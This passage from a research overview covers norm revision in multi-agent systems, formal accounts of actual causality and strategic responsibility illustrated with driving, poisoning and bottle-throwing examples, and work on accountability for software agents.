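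The labels are also yes-or-no, so a journey of 451 seconds counts as being as bad as one of two hours. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, a 2023 summary by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, lists graded labels and multiple objectives as future work.

Another limitation is what the norms can express. Emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed, so a speed limit alone may not separate clean journeys from dirty ones. The restricted search can also miss a good rule. If the current limit is 10 km/h and the right one is between 30 and 40, the program might only try speeds up to 24. Revising the norm repeatedly could in principle reach the right limit, but it brought no further improvement in these experiments.

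Data collected under a bad norm may not show how to fix it. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it causes a traffic jam. All the journeys are bad but none breaks the limit, so DDNR can use the data only to make the norm stricter, even though the limit should be raised. The authors recommend collecting data under several norms, and possibly under none.

### Norms with memory, values and language models

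Some of Alechina's other work allows norms to express more. Alechina, Logan and Perelli study dynamic norms, which have a memory. In their example, two vehicles, one travelling north to south and the other east to west, crash if they cross a junction at the same time. The norm alternates between two internal states, each of which stops one of the vehicles, like a traffic light. A norm with memory could also distinguish one step of waiting from two, which a conditional norm cannot do.

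They also give each prohibition a cost. Stopping an ambulance might cost 100 and stopping an ordinary car 1. A designer can then look for a norm that achieves the objective without exceeding a set cost at any step. They prove that this is no harder, in the worst case, than finding any dynamic norm that achieves the objective. If the designer wants to minimise the average cost instead, in some systems no norm is optimal, because adding memory can always lower the average slightly. For a restricted class of objectives, though, the designer can get as close to the lower limit as they like.

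This approach requires a complete model of the system, including what every action does, and assumes that the designer can make violations impossible. DDNR needs neither, so it is still better suited to a road full of unfamiliar vehicles.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews other researchers' extensions of norm synthesis, including methods that handle several conflicting objectives, write norms with variables, or respond to requests from agents. DDNR does not cover how agents learn to follow a revised norm. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* addresses this for agents that learn by trial and error. It treats each norm as a separate objective, lets designers rank and update norms, and gives formal guarantees on minimising violations.

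For agents built on language models, designers can write norms in ordinary language, without DDNR's fixed list of facts. The agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) receive instructions such as "do not post toxic content" and can report one another. A reported agent may be removed, after which it earns no more rewards. The researchers still assume an "oracle" that gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether an agent's transcript breaks the norms.

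A language model can also draft the norm. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a manager's stated goal into a norm with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a way to appeal. A designer could start from this draft without having any traces, but would still need evidence that following the norm achieves the goal. Labelled traces are one possible source of that evidence.

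Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to methods of this kind in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. They argue that researchers often revise norms only to make them more effective or to improve compliance, without asking whether the norms fit the values of the people subject to them. For example, a vaccination requirement may outlast the pandemic that justified it. They propose graded measures of the mismatch between norms and values, which would trigger a revision and a deliberation among those affected. Their paper is a research agenda, so these measures are not yet a working method.

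### Acknowledgements and the consortium

The two 2022 papers with Dell'Anna credit no funder and do not name the Hybrid Intelligence consortium. The same is true of an earlier version of the complexity paper, *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021), which lists all six authors at Utrecht, so the work began before Dell'Anna's time at Delft. Utrecht University's catalogue entry for *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* also lists no funder, and the 2025 paper on dynamic norms acknowledges only Perelli's Italian funding.

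The consortium does appear in the 2026 agenda on values. Two of the agenda's seven authors, Dell'Anna and Pradeep Murukannaiah of TU Delft, thank the Hybrid Intelligence Center and give its grant number. Alechina did not co-write the agenda, but it cites the DDNR paper among earlier work on norm revision.

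## Who is responsible when several agents bring about an outcome, and how can it be explained?

Sylvia Kerkhove, a doctoral student at Utrecht University, begins a 2025 paper on her project with the example of a self-driving car whose driver must still pay attention. A storm has blown a tree across the road, the driver is distracted, and the car hits the tree. The driver should have been watching, but only as a safety measure, and the car should normally have managed by itself. Trees are not usually on the road, so perhaps the storm is to blame. Kerkhove thinks nobody can settle who or what is responsible without first working out what caused the crash. Her research on the question, with Alechina and Dastani, is part of the CAUSES project.

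### Causes in a model

Researchers call this a question of actual causality because it concerns one particular crash. They use the term type causality for general claims, such as "distracted driving causes accidents".

Most formal definitions of actual causality use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. For example, the modeller may assume that there was a storm. Every other variable is endogenous, meaning that an equation determines its value from other variables. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, the modeller performs an intervention, replacing one equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it.

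A very simple model of the crash needs one equation:

collision = tree on road ∧ driver does not brake ∧ car does not brake

Something is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without it. In this model the tree, the driver's failure to brake and the car's failure to brake are all but-for causes, since changing any one of them prevents the collision. The test excludes irrelevant facts, such as the car's colour, but it does not determine which of the three deserves the blame.

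The but-for test also gives odd results when two causes are each enough on their own. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. Neither throw is a but-for cause, because the other would have shattered the bottle without it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. The version that Kerkhove uses has three conditions:

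1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, known as the witness, such that changing the candidate cause while holding the witness at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is the special case with an empty witness. To apply the full definition to the bottle, the model has to include which rock hits it:

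Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws ∧ Suzy's rock does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits ∨ Billy's rock hits

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. This imagined situation is strange, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow misses, but it isolates how the bottle actually broke. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever other facts the modeller holds fixed.

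The answer depends on the model, though. If the only equation were "bottle shatters = Suzy throws ∨ Billy throws", only the two throws together would count as a cause.

### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Agents can be held responsible for what they caused or for what they could have prevented. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019), which Alechina co-wrote while she was still at Nottingham, develops the second account. On this account, a group is responsible for an outcome if it happened, if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it given what its members knew, and if no smaller group within it had such a strategy.

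Their main example is a poisoning. Four leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison and E has one with 3 grams, while W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop in their pills. This leaves a surplus of 4 grams of antidote in the wine, and the king dies.

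No leader alone could have guaranteed the king's survival. W and S could have done it together, if W had used his pill and S had kept his, because at most 1 gram of poison would have been left over. The other responsible groups are N and S, E and S, and the trio of N, E and W. N and W are not a responsible group, because the right plan for them depended on what E did, which they did not know.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They take every order in which the four could join a group and count how often each one's arrival gives the group the power to prevent the death. S gets 6/12 and the others get 2/12 each. N brought a third as much poison as E but gets the same share, because the shares measure the power to prevent the death, not the amount of poison.

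On the causal account, Suzy is fully responsible for breaking the bottle and Billy is not responsible at all. On the strategic account, each is half responsible, because either could have broken the bottle and only the two together could have saved it. Conversely, someone who fatally shoots another person while medication has taken away their control is responsible on the causal account but not on the strategic one, because they had no strategy to avoid the death.

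The condition about knowledge is harder to state than it seems. There is always some code that opens a safe, but a person who does not know the code cannot use it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), which analyses voting and other group decisions, includes a case where simply adding this condition to the usual definition gives an unintuitive result.

### Turning a causal model into a game

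*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two accounts. Kerkhove had already worked on the theme in a 2024 master's thesis, *A Transition System for Causality and Strategic Responsibility*, with Dastani as supervisor and Alechina as second examiner. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) also related causes to strategies, but it covered only but-for causes and did not separate agents from their environment.

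The 2025 paper uses a luckier car. A human driver and a driving assistant both control its forward movement, and a detector tells the assistant about obstacles. The equations are:

driver drives on = no obstacle ∨ driver inattentive

detector signals = obstacle

assistant drives on = driver drives on ∧ detector does not signal

collision = obstacle ∧ driver drives on ∧ assistant drives on

Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is inattentive. The driver drives on, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision.

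Kerkhove and colleagues turn such a model into a concurrent game structure, which sets out the possible states of a system and the actions open to each agent in each state:

1. They divide the endogenous variables into agent variables and environment variables. The driver, the detector and the assistant are agents. The obstacle, the driver's attention and the collision belong to the environment.
2. The possible values of an agent's variable become that agent's actions. Choosing an action is an intervention, because it replaces the agent's equation with the chosen value.
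3. The causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it, gives the order of moves. The driver and the detector move first, at the same time. The assistant depends on both, so it moves second.
4. Each combination of actions leads to a new state, and the remaining equations determine what is true there.

The result is a tree with one starting state, four states after the first move and eight final states. A collision occurs in two of the eight, where both the driver and the assistant drive on. If every agent follows its equation, the game ends in the state that matches what really happened.

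### The theorem and a crash

The main theorem is that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, provided all other agents kept following their equations. The proof works because a group that departs from its equations in the game makes the same change as an intervention in the causal model, so both lead to the same facts.

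In the paper's example, the outcome is that no collision occurred, so "preventing" it means bringing about a crash. The detector could have done this by not sending a signal, since the assistant would then have driven on, and the assistant could have done it by ignoring the signal. Each is therefore a but-for cause of the car avoiding a collision. The driver is not, because the driver's only alternative was to brake.

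The theorem should be limited to groups with no unnecessary members, because its proof does not establish that condition. The driver and the assistant together also had a strategy that led to a crash, but only because the assistant had one alone, so the pair is not a cause under the definition.

Kerkhove and colleagues do not work through a crash, but their equations produce one if the detector fails and stays silent. The driver and the assistant both drive on and the car hits the tree. The theorem considers what each agent could have changed while the others followed their equations. The 2019 account asks for more, because a strategy has to work whatever the others do. Judged by the final states of the game, the two tests give different results:

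| Agent | What it could have done | But-for cause of the crash? | Could it have guaranteed no crash alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Brake | Yes | Yes |
| Detector | Signal | Yes | No, since the assistant might have ignored the signal |
| Assistant | Brake | Yes | Yes |

Under the 2019 account, the driver and the assistant would share responsibility equally and the detector would have none, even though its failure started the chain of events that led to the crash. Not knowing about the tree would not excuse the driver, who could have braked anyway. An investigator would probably find the causal answer more useful, because it helps locate the faulty part. The storm is also a but-for cause, but the theorem does not cover it because a storm has no strategies.

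The theorem therefore connects causation with a weaker kind of power than the one in the 2019 paper. Other researchers also use the weaker kind. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) defines an agent's passive responsibility by what the agent could have avoided with everyone else's strategies fixed. To apply this definition, an investigator would need to know all those strategies, which is difficult when some of the agents are people.

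For Halpern-Pearl causes with a witness, the result is more limited. Kerkhove and colleagues look for a strategy in a game built from a model in which the witness stays at its actual value. In the bottle example, they would fix the fact that Billy's rock does not hit. Suzy then has a strategy to save the bottle by not throwing, and Billy has none. But the investigator has to know the witness before building the game, so the game cannot be used to discover the cause. If the witness consists only of agents' choices, the agents in the cause and the witness together have a strategy to prevent the outcome in the ordinary game. This does not apply to the bottle example, because whether a rock hits is not a choice.

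### Chance, loops and size

These results apply to models without chance, without loops and with a finite number of values for each variable. Real traffic meets none of these conditions, because brakes sometimes fail, two merging drivers react to each other, and speed varies continuously. Kerkhove's doctoral paper suggests grouping continuous values into bands and adding time to the model, so that each driver reacts to what the other did a moment earlier. Each game also covers only one set of circumstances, so an investigator who did not know whether the driver was attentive would have to build two games.

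The size of the game is another problem. Ten agents with two options each give 1,024 final states, and twenty give more than a million. In *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove that simplifying a causal model and then building a game from it gives the same result as building the full game and then simplifying it. An analyst could therefore simplify first and avoid building the large game.

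In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) use a medical example to show how chance changes what responsibility means. A patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55%, 30% and 10%. If an adviser recommends A and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible under the usual definition, because no available strategy was certain to prevent the death. Gladyshev and colleagues would hold the adviser responsible for not choosing the safest option, even if the patient survives.

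That rule is too strict for driving. A car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident, which rises to 0.005% if it speeds up and falls to zero if it stops in a parking lot. If only the safest option were acceptable, every car would have to stop. Gladyshev and colleagues offer a second definition, under which agents are responsible only if they increase the risk, and also show how to express a fixed risk limit. They see their main contribution as the logic, which lets designers state whichever definition suits the case and check it efficiently with a program. The logic is a separate system based on strategies and probabilities, so it does not extend the theorem about causes to uncertain outcomes.

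Other researchers study causation. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a cause as something on which the outcome depends in a suitably simplified model. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses simplified models to search for causes in systems that involve chance. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps the three-part structure of the Halpern-Pearl definition but replaces the witness with any true statement that the analyst holds fixed, so the definition no longer depends on structural equations.

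### From causes to explanations

People can use a causal model to answer questions about a machine's behaviour. In the driving example, the assistant braked because the detector signalled an obstacle. If the detector had not signalled, the assistant would have driven on and the car would have crashed. Each statement corresponds to an intervention that anyone with the model can repeat. Kerkhove notes that researchers already use causal definitions to explain automated decisions, for instance by describing a neural network as a causal model so that a user can see how each component affects the result.

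Explaining an outcome requires finding its causes and choosing which ones to mention. A passenger may only want to know that there was an obstacle, while an engineer may want to know which component responded. One reason Kerkhove gives for simplifying causal models is that simpler models are easier to interpret, so her work on abstraction could eventually help with this choice.

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2025 papers include a method for producing explanations or a test of whether people find them useful. Linking causes to explanations is still an aim in this part of Alechina's work.

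### Giving an account

Kerkhove says her project aims to determine accountability for what a system does. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that accountability involves much more than identifying who was responsible. First, an agent gives an account of what it did. The person or agent entitled to that account then questions it, reaches a judgement and may order a remedy. Cranefield and Oren regard assigning responsibility as well studied, citing among others a 2017 paper that Alechina wrote with Halpern and Brian Logan, and concentrate on the stages around it. They want software agents that can give accounts or demand them.

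Their example is an earthquake relief operation. A robot carrying supplies takes a detour to let a rescue robot through, meets an obstacle that is not on its map, and arrives hours late, so injured people get worse. The human operator asks the robot why it did not request a new aerial map. It replies that a norm allows such requests only when the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the minimum age to one hour.

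No robot had broken a norm, so checking only for violations would have found nothing. A causal analysis could have found the problem, but only if the model had a variable for the age limit. The analyst could then set the limit to one hour and see whether the robot would have requested a map and avoided the obstacle. In the example, the operator learned about the limit by asking. Questioning can therefore supply variables that the modeller left out, and the analyst can then use the model to test whether they made a difference.

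Causal analysis fits best into the questioning stage. Cranefield and Oren say this stage needs both "why" questions and "what-if" questions about how things would have gone with different knowledge, plans or norms. Intervening in a causal model answers a "what-if" question directly. The model could also help an agent decide what to record and report, since a person cannot read everything a robot did, and many of the details had no effect on the outcome.

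Establishing that an agent caused an outcome does not determine what standard to apply. Cranefield and Oren imagine a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a trip to the airport and arrives 31 minutes late. The driver may well have caused the delay, but whether the delay is worth complaining about depends on whether the passenger missed an expensive flight. A contractor who followed every safety rule may have caused an accident without being liable for it, and a tribunal may still recommend new rules.

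Remedies can also cause harm. After the late delivery, the operator orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance checks to make time. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never asked a technician about the likely effects. The operator could have used a causal model to foresee the risk before giving the order, but only if the model included maintenance.
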